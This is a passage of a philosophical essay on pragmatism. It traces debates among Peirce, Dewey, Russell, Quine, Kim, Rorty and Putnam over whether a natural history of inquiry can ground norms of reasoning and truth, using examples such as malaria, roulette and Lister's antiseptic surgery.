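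By this standard, the social impulse cannot help to justify a rule of logic. Kasser (1999), in *Peirce, Psychologism, And the Doubt-Belief Theory of Inquiry*, reports that many scholars think Peirce gave up his account of doubt and belief because he came to see it as psychologism, the mistake of basing logic on facts about the mind. But Peirce did not disown the essay. In 1909 he prepared to reprint it in *Studies in the Meanings of Our Thoughts*, with notes on the statements he now considered "more or less incorrect". Wiggins quotes Peirce's later account of the essay, which presents the methods as stages in the growth of the idea of truth, beginning with wilful belief, "the most degraded of all mental conditions". Read this way, the essay is a history with a judgment of each stage, and Peirce needed his later logic to support those judgments.

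### Self-control and the choice of aims

Peirce thought that people can be right or wrong only in what they can control. In his Harvard lectures of 1903, he said that calling an uncontrollable operation of thought sound or unsound would be as ridiculous as calling the growth of your hair morally good or bad. A villager cannot help feeling a mosquito bite, and nobody blames him for it. But if he infers that bad air causes the fever because there are fewer fevers on the hill, he can stop and notice that the same reasoning would show that walking on flat ground causes it. If he notices this and keeps his conclusion anyway, we can blame him as we would for any other careless act. Peirce concluded that the difference between good and bad reasoning is a special case of the difference between good and bad conduct.

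This explains how an ought can apply to reasoning at all, but not which reasoning to approve of. The friend who avoided the newspaper was controlling his thoughts too. To choose between the friend's way and the scientist's, Peirce needed an aim, so he made logic depend on ethics, and ethics on esthetics, by which he meant the study of what is admirable in itself. Parker explains this order by treating thinking truly as one way of acting rightly, and acting rightly as pursuing what is admirable.

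The hermit is still a problem at this level. In 1877 Peirce said that it would be an impertinence to call the tenacious man irrational, and in 1903 he said that any aim a person can pursue consistently is beyond criticism once firmly adopted, except for "the quite impertinent criticism of outsiders". He also held that an aim nobody can consistently pursue is a bad one, and the hermit cannot be sure of keeping his belief, since a pedlar may climb the hill one day. But this is again only a prediction that the hermit may fail.

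Peirce also suggested, tentatively, that the highest good is the process by which the world becomes more orderly and reasonable. Anyone who admires this process has a reason to prefer science to the hermit's life in his hut. Parker thinks this part of Peirce's work answers the historian Louis Menand's complaint that pragmatists take people's interests for granted and cannot say which are worth pursuing. Peirce did at least try to say which are, and he did not try to deduce the answer from psychology. But if the hermit admires peace of mind more than reasonableness, Peirce can only tell him that he admires the wrong thing, not that he has made a logical error.

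### The opinion that inquiry would reach

If logic is the study of how to think in order to reach the truth, Peirce also needs an account of truth on which a censor could not make an opinion true by suppressing dissent. He had given one in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, where he explained the truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example was the speed of light. One scientist studies the transits of Venus, another the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others use laboratory methods. Their results differ at first but converge as each scientist improves his method, whatever he may have hoped to find.

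Peirce thought that a tenacious man has no such conception, and can use the word "truth" only to stress his determination to keep his opinion. His example came from the medieval philosopher Scotus Erigena, who was explaining a line of poetry in which hellebore, a poisonous plant, kills Socrates. Erigena wrote that Helleborus was a Greek philosopher, and that Socrates had died of grief after losing an argument to him.

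On Peirce's account, actual agreement does not make an opinion true. He allowed that people might be perverse enough to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasted. It would still be false, because another race with a talent for investigation would reach a different opinion if it carried its inquiries far enough. So the council cannot make the bad-air belief true by burning every net. In a passage from 1905, quoted in *The pragmatists on truth*, Peirce advised an inquirer to say that he wants "a state of belief unassailable by doubt". This aim is more demanding than settled opinion, since the hermit's opinion is settled but one summer with a net could overturn it.

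Henry Jackman, in *Pragmatism's Family Feud*, points out that the other race might be as perverse as ours. He thinks Peirce has to restrict "all who investigate" to ideal scientists with no practical interest in the answer. But then a defender of authority could also get agreement by leaving out everyone who disagrees. The two restrictions differ somewhat, since the defender of authority excludes people for their opinions, while Peirce could exclude them for refusing to look at evidence, whatever their opinions. Jackman's objection still has some force, because Peirce cannot recommend science on the grounds that it produces agreement if he has already used scientific standards to decide whose agreement counts.

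### Lost facts

Peirce considered an objection to his view that the truth is what investigators would finally agree on. The view seems to imply that there is no truth about things nobody can recover, such as forgotten details of history and the lost books of the ancients. He replied that it is "unphilosophical" to suppose, of any clear question, that investigation would never answer it if carried far enough. As he pointed out, nobody a few years earlier would have expected to find out what the stars are made of.

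In *Of Hopes and Hinges*, Klemick takes up Misak's example of how many times Winston Churchill sneezed in 1945. It seems doubtful that anyone will ever find out. But Klemick's main point is that if truth is by definition what inquiry would reach, we need a reason to believe that inquiry would recover every such fact, and we have none. Showing that we cannot be sure any given fact is lost for good falls far short of this.

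How much lost facts damage Peirce's account depends on whether he was defining truth. Hookway, Misak and Wiggins think he was only describing what we can expect of a true belief, in which case lost facts are cases where the expectation fails. Klemick defends reading it as a definition, citing a 1901 dictionary entry in which Peirce wrote that the truth of "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" *consists in* the fact that the further we push our studies, the more strongly they force this conclusion on us, or would if they went on forever. If Peirce meant this strictly, lost facts such as Churchill's sneezes are counterexamples to his definition.

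A defender of the pragmatist account could include inquiries that people might have made while the evidence still existed. A secretary could have recorded each of Churchill's sneezes, and on this view the true number is the one she would have written down. But she would have written down that number because Churchill sneezed that many times. The sneezes explain what the inquiry would have found, so the inquiry cannot make the number correct.

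Peirce's better answer is to treat the final opinion as something inquirers hope for. In 1878 he wrote that the followers of science are "fully persuaded" that investigation will solve every question it applies to, but in a later revision of the essay he called this a "cheerful hope". Hookway quotes Peirce comparing another hope, that people have an ultimate aim they can attain, to a rule in whist. When three cards remain, the rule is to assume that they lie so that you can still win the odd trick, because otherwise you will lose it anyway. Similarly, a historian looking for a lost book of Aristotle's has to proceed as if it survives, because otherwise there is no point in looking. Klemick argues that a belief needs evidence but a hope needs mainly a practical justification, so the historian can reasonably hope that the book survives without having grounds to believe it.

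Jackman finds this distinction hard to reconcile with Peirce's account of belief. If a belief is a readiness to act, and the historian's hope makes him act as a belief would, then the hope seems to be a belief. But people act differently on hopes than on beliefs. The whist player leads as if his partner held the ace, but he would not bet his house on it, though he might if he had seen the card.

The hope supports a conditional ought: anyone who wants an answer to a question ought to proceed as if inquiry could provide one. It does not explain what makes the answer true, and Klemick defends the hope without accepting any definition of truth in terms of inquiry. Peirce could do the same and admit that Churchill sneezed a definite number of times, whether or not anyone could ever discover the number. Similarly, a villager searching the church accounts is right to hope for some sign of what killed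 a shepherd three centuries ago, but the death had a cause even if the villager finds no sign of it.

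## Can a natural history of thinking say which thinking is sound?

By 1902 Peirce treated logic as the study of how people ought to think and wanted to keep psychology out of it. Dewey instead proposed that logicians study thinking much as naturalists study animals. They would trace what prompts thinking, what stages it passes through and where it ends. He made this proposal in his essays for *Studies in Logical Theory* (1903), a volume from his department at the University of Chicago, for which he wrote four of the eleven essays. James welcomed the work with delight in *The Chicago School* (1904), announcing that "Chicago has a School of Thought!" Peirce thought Dewey had left out the most important part of logic, which is telling good reasoning from bad.

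### Dewey's case against pure logic

Dewey's main opponent was Hermann Lotze, a German philosopher who had published his *Logic* in 1874. Lotze's pure logic deals with forms of thought that hold good everywhere, "irrespective of any difference in the objects". A separate inquiry concerns how far thought in these forms gives an adequate account of reality. Applied logic deals with how particular subjects resist the forms, and with ways of getting round that resistance. Dewey pointed out that, on this division, everything a scientist at work or a family deciding how to reduce its expenses does to find an answer belongs to applied logic, as a set of devices for removing obstacles.

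Dewey preferred to begin with people who think without having a theory of thinking. They think when they need to, just as they take a walk or eat dinner at other times, and their thinking succeeds if it removes the difficulty and lets them get on. They ask what confirms a particular thought, not how thought in general relates to reality in general, which Dewey believed nobody could answer. Scientists often have trouble fitting one set of facts to one group of ideas, and he suspected that philosophers had turned this ordinary trouble into a gulf between all facts and all ideas.

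Dewey supported this with a short history of science. At first nobody investigates a subject, because nothing about it seems puzzling. Once a problem appears, people collect facts without much order and speculate, often wildly. Later, they use ideas to decide what to observe, and observations to correct the ideas. Along the way, accepted facts turn into mere opinions and hypotheses into accepted facts. Astronomers, for instance, once counted it as a fact that the sun goes round the earth and as speculation that the earth moves. Dewey thought such changes would be a "monstrosity" if facts and ideas were two fixed kinds of being. They are easy to understand if "fact" and "idea" are temporary roles that inquirers assign to what they are relying on and what they are trying out.

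Lotze could not keep thought and its material apart. He held that the mind receives its impressions by a mechanism, without any action of thought, but also that these impressions need some shaping before thought can combine them. In *Essays in Experimental Logic*, where Dewey reprinted his criticism of Lotze, Dewey quoted a Professor Jones, who said that Lotze first attributed everything to sense and then everything to thought.

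Logicians' standard reply to any proposal like Dewey's was that a belief's origin is distinct from its validity. Dewey considered this reply out of date. Since Darwin, biologists had learned what an organ is worth by finding out what situation it helps an animal deal with, and how it changed as situations changed. He thought logicians should treat kinds of judgement and inference the same way. A historian of thinking describes a sequence of steps, while someone who takes the normative view, Dewey wrote, waits until the sequence ends and then judges every step by what came of it.

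So Dewey did claim to judge thought as well as describe it. But the outcome of a single episode is a poor guide to the reasoning in it. A roulette player sees red come up six times, decides that black is due, stakes his savings on black and wins. Anyone who follows this sequence to its end and looks back will find that a bad inference led to a good outcome. To condemn the inference, a critic has to consider what would happen to people who regularly bet this way. A naturalist could find that out by keeping records of many players, and would see that those who bet on black after a run of red do no better than those who bet at random. But the critic is then judging the inference by the general tendency of a habit, which Dewey does not mention in his sentence about outcomes.

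### Peirce's response

Peirce reviewed the book in *The Nation* in 1904. He wrote that Dewey seemed to regard logic as a natural history of thought. Peirce thought nobody could expect such a study to judge some ways of thinking sound and others unsound. He added that Dewey's willingness to do without such judgments confirmed how urgently the age needed a normative science of logic.

Peirce was ruder in a letter to Dewey that June. He feared that replacing normative logic with natural history would make the rules of reasoning lax, and he thought Dewey and his students were already engaged in "a debauch of loose reasoning". He professed surprise that living in Chicago had not made Dewey more impressed by the difference between right and wrong, but he also assured him of his deep respect and sympathy. In a second letter, dated April 1905 and probably never sent, he complained that Dewey's book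 would forbid the kind of research Peirce had been doing for eighteen years.

Writing in 1914, Geyer found protests by Peirce against James and Schiller but none against Dewey, and concluded that Dewey's views were very close to Peirce's original pragmatism. The letters were still unpublished then, and Geyer had evidently missed the review.

Peirce was plainly right in one of his complaints to Dewey, which was that Dewey took Lotze's failure as proof of his own view, as though one of the two had to be right. Lotze based the laws of logic on self-evidence, and a critic can reasonably ask why what seems evident to us should be true. But Peirce did not rely on self-evidence in that way. He agreed that Lotze's logic was indefensible and thought he had a better one, which Dewey had not examined.

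Peirce also argued that a naturalist studies the thoughts that occur and takes an interest in the fact that other conceivable ones do not, while a logician has to consider conceivable thoughts whether or not anyone has them. Before any visitor comes to the village by the marsh, nobody there has suspected insects, so a history of the villagers' thinking will not include that idea. Yet whether the low number of fevers on the hill favours bad air over insects is already a definite question, and the answer is no, since there are fewer insects on the hill as well. Dewey would have to reply that a historian may compare what the villagers did with what they might have done. Historians of science routinely do this, but a historian who calls the villagers' inference weak because they overlooked another explanation is relying on a standard, and Peirce wanted to know where that standard came from.

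The review also describes two sorts of specialist. Some want only the people inside a science to judge its methods. Others, such as physical chemists and physiological psychologists, make good use of ideas from other fields. Christopher Hookway, who discusses the dispute in *The Pragmatic Maxim* (2012), calls judgement from within a field internal criticism and judgement that draws on outside ideas external criticism. When one villager tells another that he has counted the same fever twice, the criticism is internal, because everybody in the village agrees that each fever counts once. A visitor who says they should have compared houses with nets to houses without them is making an external criticism, because no villager has ever tested anything by comparing two groups that differ in a single respect.

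Peirce thought that external criticism requires a logic belonging to no science in particular. Neither physiologists nor psychologists can decide from the rules of their own field alone whether a method that works on nerves can be trusted on memories. But his examples support Dewey more than he noticed. The psychologists who borrowed from physiology took their new standards from another successful inquiry, not from pure logic, then tried them out and kept what helped. A standard from outside psychology can therefore still come from inquiry. The borrowing does not explain, however, why success with nerves should be any reason to expect success with memories. Moving from one to the other is an inductive inference, and a list of past borrowings, some of which worked, is only a premise for it.

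Peirce gave little evidence for his charge that a natural history of thinking loosens the rules of reasoning. The charge concerns how a doctrine affects the people who hold it, so testing it would mean studying how they think.

### Farming, surgery and law

Dewey's fullest answer to this kind of criticism came more than thirty years later, in *Logic* (1938), and by then he was citing Peirce as an ally. Dewey accepted that how people think differs from how they ought to think, and compared this to the difference between bad farming and good. Many farmers still use methods that produce much less than newer ones. An expert who tells such a farmer that he should work differently is passing on methods that have given better results when tried, and does not need an ideal "drawn from the blue". Dewey held that we know some methods of inquiry are better than others in the same way we know this about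 methods of surgery, road-making or navigation. The better methods are not perfect, but they are the best that experience has so far shown for getting certain results, and they then serve as a standard for further work.

Surgery illustrates Dewey's idea that rules can come out of a practice and then govern it. In the 1860s surgeons commonly operated with unwashed hands and instruments. Joseph Lister, in Glasgow, began to treat wounds and instruments with carbolic acid after reading Louis Pasteur's work on fermentation. In his records, 16 of 35 patients died after amputations before the change, and 6 of 40 died afterwards. These figures are descriptive, but surgeons drew a rule from results like them, and today a surgeon who operates with dirty instruments has done wrong even if the patient recovers. Dewey could likewise fault the lucky roulette player even though the player won.

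Dewey described the law in similar terms. People made agreements long before there were courts to enforce them. Lawyers drew the rules of contract from these dealings, not from a higher authority, and the rules then determined which dealings counted as contracts. In Dewey's words, "when they are formed they are also formative". He thought that the forms of logic likewise develop out of inquiry and come to control it, and that there would be no logic without problem solvers. According to Suppes, Dewey thought that people too seldom understood why some inquiries succeed and others fail, and he made the conditions of success the subject of logic.

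Lister's case also bears on Peirce's demand for external criticism. Lister's standard was external to the surgery of his time, and many surgeons resisted it. He could still hope to persuade them, because they wanted their patients to live and could count the deaths. His criticism was external to their methods but not to their aim. Dewey's comparison works best in this situation, where experience can show that one method reaches an aim more reliably than another. Anyone who has that aim then has a reason to change methods, but the reason is conditional, like the ought that James compared to health.

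### Warranted assertibility

For Dewey, an inquirer aims at warranted assertibility, as a farmer aims at a crop. A claim earns this standing by surviving competent inquiry. Dewey avoided the usual names for the result of an inquiry, "belief" and "knowledge", because "belief" suggests a private state of mind and "knowledge" is often supposed to have an object apart from any inquiry. He chose a term for what people may assert, without implying that it is settled for good, because later inquiries may reopen the matter.

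Warrant in this sense differs from truth. In 1850 a careful physician could assert that the air of marshes caused malaria. The best inquiries available supported him, and draining marshes did reduce the disease. In 1897 Ronald Ross found the malaria parasite in mosquitoes, and the physician's claim later lost its warrant. The cause of malaria had not changed, but if "true" meant "warranted", the claim would have been true in 1850 and false fifty years later. Dewey could avoid this conclusion because he was replacing the word "knowledge", not "truth". In a footnote, he adopted Peirce's definition of truth as the opinion that all who investigate will finally agree on.

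In his 1939 essay "Dewey's New Logic", Bertrand Russell reported that he had looked up "truth" in the index and found only a reference to the footnote and the words "See assertibility, warranted". He also mocked the definition, saying that if the ultimate opinion is the last one in time, truth will depend on the last man alive on a freezing planet, who will be too busy keeping warm to think very well. Peirce had already answered this objection by allowing that the human race might stick to an error until it died out.

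Russell's more serious point in the essay was that Dewey made inquiry fundamental in place of truth, then defined inquiry so broadly that it covered a drill sergeant training his recruits. To exclude the sergeant, Dewey would have to say that an inquirer is trying to find something out. If that means arriving at a truth, he needs the notion of truth to explain inquiry.

In *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth* (1940), Russell asked whether true beliefs differ from false ones in the success of their effects or in some other relation to the relevant events. He took Dewey to have chosen success. In *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945), he illustrated what he thought would follow. If somebody asks a disciple of Dewey whether he had coffee with his breakfast, the disciple cannot simply try to remember. He has to make himself believe first that he had coffee and then that he had none, observe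 the consequences of each belief, and compare them to see which he finds more satisfactory.

Dewey had already rejected this reading in "Propositions, Warranted Assertibility, and Truth" (1941). He had always counted consequences as a test only if inquirers brought them about by some operation and they resolved the particular problem that led to the inquiry. He accused Russell of turning a doubtful situation into a personal doubt, and the doubt into private discomfort, so that truth became whatever relieves the discomfort. In Dewey's account, the only desire involved was to solve the problem "as honestly and impartially as possible", and the only satisfaction was that the answer met the problem's conditions.

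Dewey also used the word "correspondence" for his own view. An idea corresponds to the facts, he wrote, as a key answers to a lock or a solution answers to a problem. He thought Russell's version mysterious. Russell held that a true belief corresponds to an event that caused it, but Dewey could not see how anyone would check that the two agree if we know about the event only through such beliefs.

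This answers the breakfast example. Dewey's disciple would check the coffee pot for grounds or ask whoever made the toast, regardless of which answer he preferred. The comparison with a key works less well, because a key made for one door will often open another. We can't say whether the bad-air belief resolved the villagers' situation until we know whether their problem was how to have fewer fevers or what causes them. Dewey's phrase about honesty and impartiality has the same gap. Honest inquirers care about getting the right answer, and he made this part of the aim of inquiry without saying why anyone should adopt that aim.

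### What fixes the aim?

Even in farming the aim is less settled than Dewey's comparison suggests. In the 1920s farmers on the southern Great Plains ploughed up huge areas of grassland for wheat and had good harvests. When drought came in the 1930s, the bare soil blew away. An expert who recommended the plough in 1925 and one who condemned it ten years later could have agreed about every harvest and disagreed only about how many years should count. Most of the families who lived there knew they wanted the soil to last. But some of the wheat belonged to speculators from the towns, who came to sow and harvest and meant to sell up in a year or two, so for them ploughing up the grassland had been a good method.

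Inquiry can have speculators too. Suppose a manufacturer hires a chemist to keep the public unsure whether its paint is poisonous. He chooses small samples, stops his trials early and publishes only the results that suit his employer. Experience shows that such methods achieve their purpose, so by the farming standard they seem to be good.

Dewey would answer that the chemist isn't inquiring into whether the paint is poisonous. In *Logic*, he compared taking up an inquiry to entering a contract, since both commit a person to observing certain conditions. Welchman (2002) reads Dewey's norms of inquiry as hypothetical imperatives, which bind those who join the practice. So a person who wants to know whether the paint is poisonous ought to use large enough samples, but the chemist, who has some other purpose, has broken no rule that binds him.

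This is too lenient on the chemist, as the idea of a contract suggests. His articles reassure the public only because readers think he was trying to find out the truth. He presents himself as having signed the contract and profits from others' belief that he has, so they can hold him to its terms whatever he privately wanted. The norms therefore apply more widely than Welchman's phrase may suggest, to anyone who offers work to others as the result of inquiry. But they still do not apply to a man who openly says he has no interest in the truth about paint and publishes nothing.

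Another answer, from Dewey, was that people can inquire into their aims as well as their methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he lived through great social and economic change and was dissatisfied with both traditional moral norms and traditional philosophical ethics. In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929) he distinguished what people desire from what is desirable. Wanting a thing raises the question of whether it is desirable, and he thought only a child would try to settle that question by repeating "I want it". An adult can find out what causes his desire and what will happen if he satisfies it. Someone who wants a third glass of whisky may lose the desire when he considers the drive home. Dewey held that to call a thing desirable is to judge it in the light of such knowledge.

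The American philosopher Morton White attacked this step in "Value and Obligation in Dewey and Lewis" (1949). He compared Dewey's distinction to the one between looking red and being red. A white wall looks red at sunset, but a tomato is red, which we may explain by saying that it looks red to normal people in normal light. Dewey seemed to explain "desirable" in the same way, as what people desire under suitable conditions, which include knowing the causes and consequences. But the explanation of "red" only describes how people respond to tomatoes, and we don't conclude that anyone has a duty to see them as red. White could not see why a description of how well-informed people respond to whisky should be any different. Unless we accept that people ought to see tomatoes as red, Dewey has shown only what people would desire under suitable conditions, not what they ought to desire.

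Sidney Hook, a former student of Dewey's, defended him the following year, arguing that White had considered the judgement apart from the situations in which people make it. People ask whether something is desirable when their desires conflict, or when acting on a desire has brought trouble, and they have to decide what to do. A discovery about causes and consequences then helps them answer that question and so guides their choice. Discovering the colour of a tomato usually does not help anyone settle a question of this kind.

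Hook gives a fair account of how facts guide choices, but they can do so because the person already cares about some of the consequences, and White can reply that the ought comes from this care. A man might want revenge on his brother. He knows how the quarrel began and what they will both lose by revenge, and after much reflection he wants it as much as ever. If "desirable" means what an informed person desires, then his revenge is desirable. Hook may say that the man has solved his problem, but the brother will not think this settles whether he ought to take revenge. White was right that no amount of information about desires produces an ought that applies to people regardless of what they want.

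The corresponding step from what people believe to what is credible is less doubtful. A man is confident that a certain horse will win because of a tip, and then learns that a bookmaker paid for the tip to be spread. Unless he has some other reason to favor the horse, he can hardly say that he now knows where his confidence came from and is just as confident as before. The man who wants revenge can easily say the equivalent about his desire. Since people think their own beliefs true, as Peirce observed, such a discovery counts against a belief by the believer's own standards. Dewey's method of examining causes and consequences can therefore rely on the believer's concern with truth, and it may have nothing similar to rely on in the case of desire. The method does not create that concern, but believers usually have it already.

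### Quine's engineering

A similar argument followed the publication of W. V. Quine's "Epistemology Naturalized" in 1969. Earlier empiricists had hoped to justify science by translating its statements into statements about sensory experience. Quine argued that this could not succeed, because most individual statements about the world have no separate set of experiences to confirm them. He proposed that philosophers instead study how people get from the stimulation of their senses to theories about the world. "Why not settle for psychology?" he asked. He accepted using science to study science because he had given up hope of finding a firmer foundation for it.

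Jaegwon Kim replied in "What Is 'Naturalized Epistemology'?" (1988) that Quine had changed the subject. Psychologists can discover that a certain stimulation causes a certain belief, but whether the stimulation is good evidence for the belief is a different question. The smell of the marsh may cause a villager to blame the air, and we could describe his nose and brain completely without learning whether he has a good reason to. Kim thought nobody could give up this second question and still claim to study knowledge, because knowing something requires being justified in believing it.

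Kim also argued that Quine's psychologist could not get rid of norms. To discover what people believe, we have to assume that they are more or less reasonable. If a villager shuts his window every evening at dusk, we say he thinks the night air is harmful, because this belief would make sense of what he does. Peirce had made a related complaint when he told Dewey that the "thought" in Dewey's natural history could not be the thought that logicians study. Kim accepted that a justified belief must have factual features that make it justified. But he objected that a description of those features does not by itself tell us which ones to count in the belief's favour.

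Quine explained the normative part of his theory in a 1986 reply to Morton White, who had put to him a question White once raised about Dewey. Quine said that he had never meant to settle for describing whatever people do. He considered normative epistemology a branch of engineering, "the technology of truth-seeking", which borrows from any science that helps. Its practitioners use mathematics to expose the roulette player's mistake, experimental psychology to expose illusions, and cognitive psychology to guard against wishful thinking. In his view this involves no ultimate values, because the only issue is what works for a given end. Once we specify the end, an "ought" becomes simply a description of which means would achieve it.

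Everybody in a casino may believe that black is due at roulette after a run of red, and a psychologist who studied only their minds would find a widespread habit but no mistake. We see the mistake when we also look at the wheel, where earlier spins do not influence later ones. Peirce was therefore right that facts about thinkers alone cannot distinguish sound thinking from unsound. But Dewey proposed to study thinkers together with their environment, which he insisted is part of any inquiry. He held that an account which refers doubts and ideas to an isolated mind cannot connect inquiry with logic. A natural history that covers the wheel as well as the gamblers can show that everyone in the casino is reasoning badly, given that they want to predict where the ball will land.

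Quine assumed this last condition. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990) he wrote that successful prediction decides who is winning in science, as runs and outs do in baseball, and that this makes science the game it is. The remark resembles Dewey's contract and has the same limit, because nobody is obliged to do science.

Engineers also have to find out whether a method works before they can recommend it. Suppose a weather forecaster has a new rule of thumb that has been right on nine of the last ten days. She needs standards of evidence to decide whether ten days are enough and whether the one miss was a fluke. If anyone doubts those standards, she can only test them by relying on other standards. Kim could say that testing effectiveness therefore requires justification, which Quine hoped to reduce to effectiveness. Quine would not have denied it. He often compared scientists to sailors who must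 repair their ship at sea, replacing one plank while they stand on the rest. Similarly, toolmakers have made accurate rulers with the help of cruder ones. They could do this because the cruder rulers were good enough to reveal some of their own errors. A forecaster whose standards of evidence were bad enough might never find out that her rule of thumb had failed.

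## Can the standards of a whole community be wrong?

Dewey and Quine compared good thinking to a technique that people improve by trying it out. A community can improve its thinking this way only if it notices its failures, and what it counts as failure depends partly on its own standards. In 1909 Bertrand Russell argued that pragmatists recognised no standard except success, and that people who agreed with them would end up settling disputes by force.

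### Ironclads and Maxim guns

In his essay "Pragmatism", Russell drew on Schiller's remark that society's recognition of a view tends to make it work. Suppose the council in the village by the marsh takes the house of anyone who doubts that bad air causes the fever. Believing that bad air causes it is then useful. Russell inferred that, on Schiller's theory, persecution could make a false doctrine true. Military force would have to settle disputes between rival beliefs, and "ironclads and Maxim guns must be the ultimate arbiters of metaphysical truth."

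Russell argued that two sides can submit their quarrel to "a standard outside the disputants" if there is a truth that neither has made, since one side may know it while the other does not. They have no such standard if the only way to learn who is right is to see who succeeds. Russell considered the reply that public opinion usually keeps the peace, and answered that it does so because people form it, at least in theory, by asking who is in the right. Pragmatists would have public opinion follow the community's interests instead, and they could not count justice among those interests because they derive justice from them. Russell concluded that peace requires a standard of justice that is "a cause, not an effect, of the wishes of the community".

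Russell granted that James did not want anyone to fight. His argument also does not apply to Peirce, who said that a belief could be false even if the whole human race accepted it. Believing in an independent truth does not make people peaceful, either. In the Thirty Years' War, Catholics and Protestants agreed that there was a truth about God that neither side had made, and they killed one another over what it was. Russell claimed only that such a truth makes a peaceful settlement possible in theory. But he was right that people appeal to something besides strength. A woman who says that a court decided her case wrongly does not mean that her side was weaker. Anyone who treats a community's standards as final has to explain what she does mean.

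### Rorty on "justified" and "true"

Seventy years later Richard Rorty defended a view closer to the one Russell had attacked. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), he argued that justification is social: a person is justified in saying something if his peers, by the standards they share, accept his reasons for it. A physician who blamed marsh air for disease in 1850 could give his colleagues every reason they asked for, and on Rorty's view that is all justification requires. Rorty held that people can use some of their standards to criticise others, but cannot step outside all of them to compare them with the world. In *Universalist Grandeur, Romantic Depth, Pragmatist Cunning*, he traced the wish to do so to Plato, who believed that something beyond humanity "sets a standard which human beings are obliged to respect". Rorty distrusted this idea much as he distrusted the idea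 that people need God to tell them how to behave.

Rorty did not define truth as agreement, however. When Jaegwon Kim accused him of "socializing" truth, he replied (quoted in Voparil 2026, *On Not Selling Human Freedom Short*) that saying nothing makes beliefs true is different from saying that social approval makes them true, and he held only the first view.

Rorty described how people use the word "true" rather than defining it. They use it to commend a belief, and to generalise, as in "Everything the midwife told me is true", which saves repeating all that she said. They also use it to caution one another, as when someone says "Your belief is justified, but it may not be true" to warn that somebody may one day raise an objection nobody has thought of yet.

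With this third use, a villager can grant that the bad-air belief is justified by every standard his village has and still say that it may not be true. On Rorty's account, he means that a different audience might reject it. But he has in mind an audience with good objections. His grandchildren would also reject the belief if they joined a cult that blamed the fever on cats, and he was not worrying about that. Rorty then has to explain how a good objection differs from one that merely persuades people. Huw Price thinks that conversation needs a stronger norm than this caution.

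### Putnam's principles and Rorty's reply

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who was married to Ruth Anna Putnam, shared much of Rorty's pragmatism but thought that he had lost the difference between being right and seeming right. In "Realism with a Human Face", Putnam set out five principles about warrant, a term he took from Dewey:

1. There is usually a fact of the matter about whether a statement is warranted.
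2. Whether it is warranted does not depend on whether most of the speaker's cultural peers would say so.
3. Standards of warrant are historical products, which change over time.
4. They always reflect people's interests and values.
5. People can reform them, and some standards are better than others.

Rorty accepted the third and fourth principles. Putnam based the second on our concept of warrant, not on eternal rules of reasoning, and said that even relativists respect it in practice. They know that most of their peers find their arguments unconvincing, but they keep arguing because they think they are justified. If warrant depended on what the majority thought, they ought to stop arguing.

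Putnam's dispute with Rorty over the fifth principle concerned Rorty's claim in *Consequences of Pragmatism* (1982) that new ways of talking and acting are better "in the sense that they come to seem clearly better than their predecessors". Putnam imagined that neofascists take over Western culture, deal savagely with Jews, foreigners and communists, and come to feel that they are coping better than before. If the neofascists' opponents win instead, those opponents will feel the same about their own changes. By Rorty's formula, either outcome would be an improvement. Putnam replied that whether a change is a reform is logically independent of whether it seems to be one. Otherwise it would make no sense to argue that something most people call a reform is not one.

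Rorty answered in 1993, in a paper reprinted as *Hilary Putnam and the Relativist Menace* (1998). He quoted several passages from Putnam with which he "wholeheartedly" agreed. In one, Putnam says that people cannot view the world without reflecting their interests and values, but are still committed to regarding some views as better than others. Rorty could not see how someone who believed this could also believe in a kind of warrant independent of every community. He imagined a woman whom everyone around her, apart from one or two dubious characters, considers slightly crazy after listening patiently to her reasons and trying to talk her out of her opinion. Rorty held that she could still be warranted only if there were a natural order of reasons that settled whether she was justified, regardless of whether she could justify herself to anybody.

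Suppose a woman living beside a marsh claims that insects, not the marsh air, cause fever. She has kept records of forty beds for two summers, half of them with nets, and nearly all the fevers were in the beds without nets. Her neighbours say that counting beds proves nothing about air. By Rorty's account her claim is unwarranted, which is hard to believe. Rejecting this conclusion does not require belief in a natural order of reasons. Her records are good evidence because nets keep out insects but not air, and because forty beds are enough to make luck an unlikely explanation.

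Rorty's account also has an odd implication for a neighbour who is undecided. If the quality of the woman's evidence depends on what the village will accept, he should ask the other villagers and ignore the records. But if every villager does this, they will all wait for each other's verdict, and none will reach one until somebody looks at the beds. Rorty could reply that his account describes warrant as an observer sees it, and that the villagers themselves should look at the beds. That is sensible, but it means the villagers' own question is not about what the village accepts, and the woman may be the only one who answers it correctly.

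### Is "better by our lights" a judgement?

In the same paper Rorty amended his formula so that changes count as better if they come to seem better *to us*. By "us" he meant people "whom we can recognize as better versions of ourselves", which excludes neofascists. Critics might object that the new formula only describes which changes people like Rorty would approve of.

A person can report his community's standards without judging by them. A man may say that his club's standards require members to pay their gambling debts before their tailors, and have no opinion about whether they should. But when Rorty called the end of slavery an improvement, he was using his community's standards to judge slavery, just as someone who reads a thermometer is making a claim about the room rather than the thermometer. Relying on his own standards does not make a person's judgement defective.

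We can tell a judgement from a report by asking what would follow if the standards had been different. If "slavery is wrong" only reported what people now approve of, then slavery would not have been wrong if people had never stopped approving of it. Someone who judges that slavery is wrong will say that people would then have gone on doing wrong without knowing it. Rorty's first formula gives the wrong answer, as the neofascist example shows. The amended formula improves on it, but only because it includes the evaluative word "better" in the phrase "better versions of ourselves".

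The philosopher Jennifer Case argued in 1995 that the amendment changes nothing, because a change can seem good to us and still be bad. Wellon replies that Putnam and Case can only mean that anyone might be mistaken about a reform, and that this is true but empty until some society's standards determine what counts as a mistake. Putnam's point does not help people decide whether a particular change is a reform, but he was not offering a test. It rules out the theory that a community's approval settles the question, even if nobody has a better theory.

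Rorty used the word "better" to explain "better", so he had not defined it, and he may not have wanted to. If he did not want to, he was condemning slavery as most people do, without a philosophical theory behind the judgement. In *The Contingency of Community*, in the London Review of Books, he took up a question from the political philosopher Michael Sandel: "If one's convictions are only relatively valid, why stand for them unflinchingly?" Rorty answered that "only" suggests a superior kind of conviction, which one could justify to everybody, whatever they cared about. If no conviction worth having can be justified that way, people need not be ashamed that theirs can't be.

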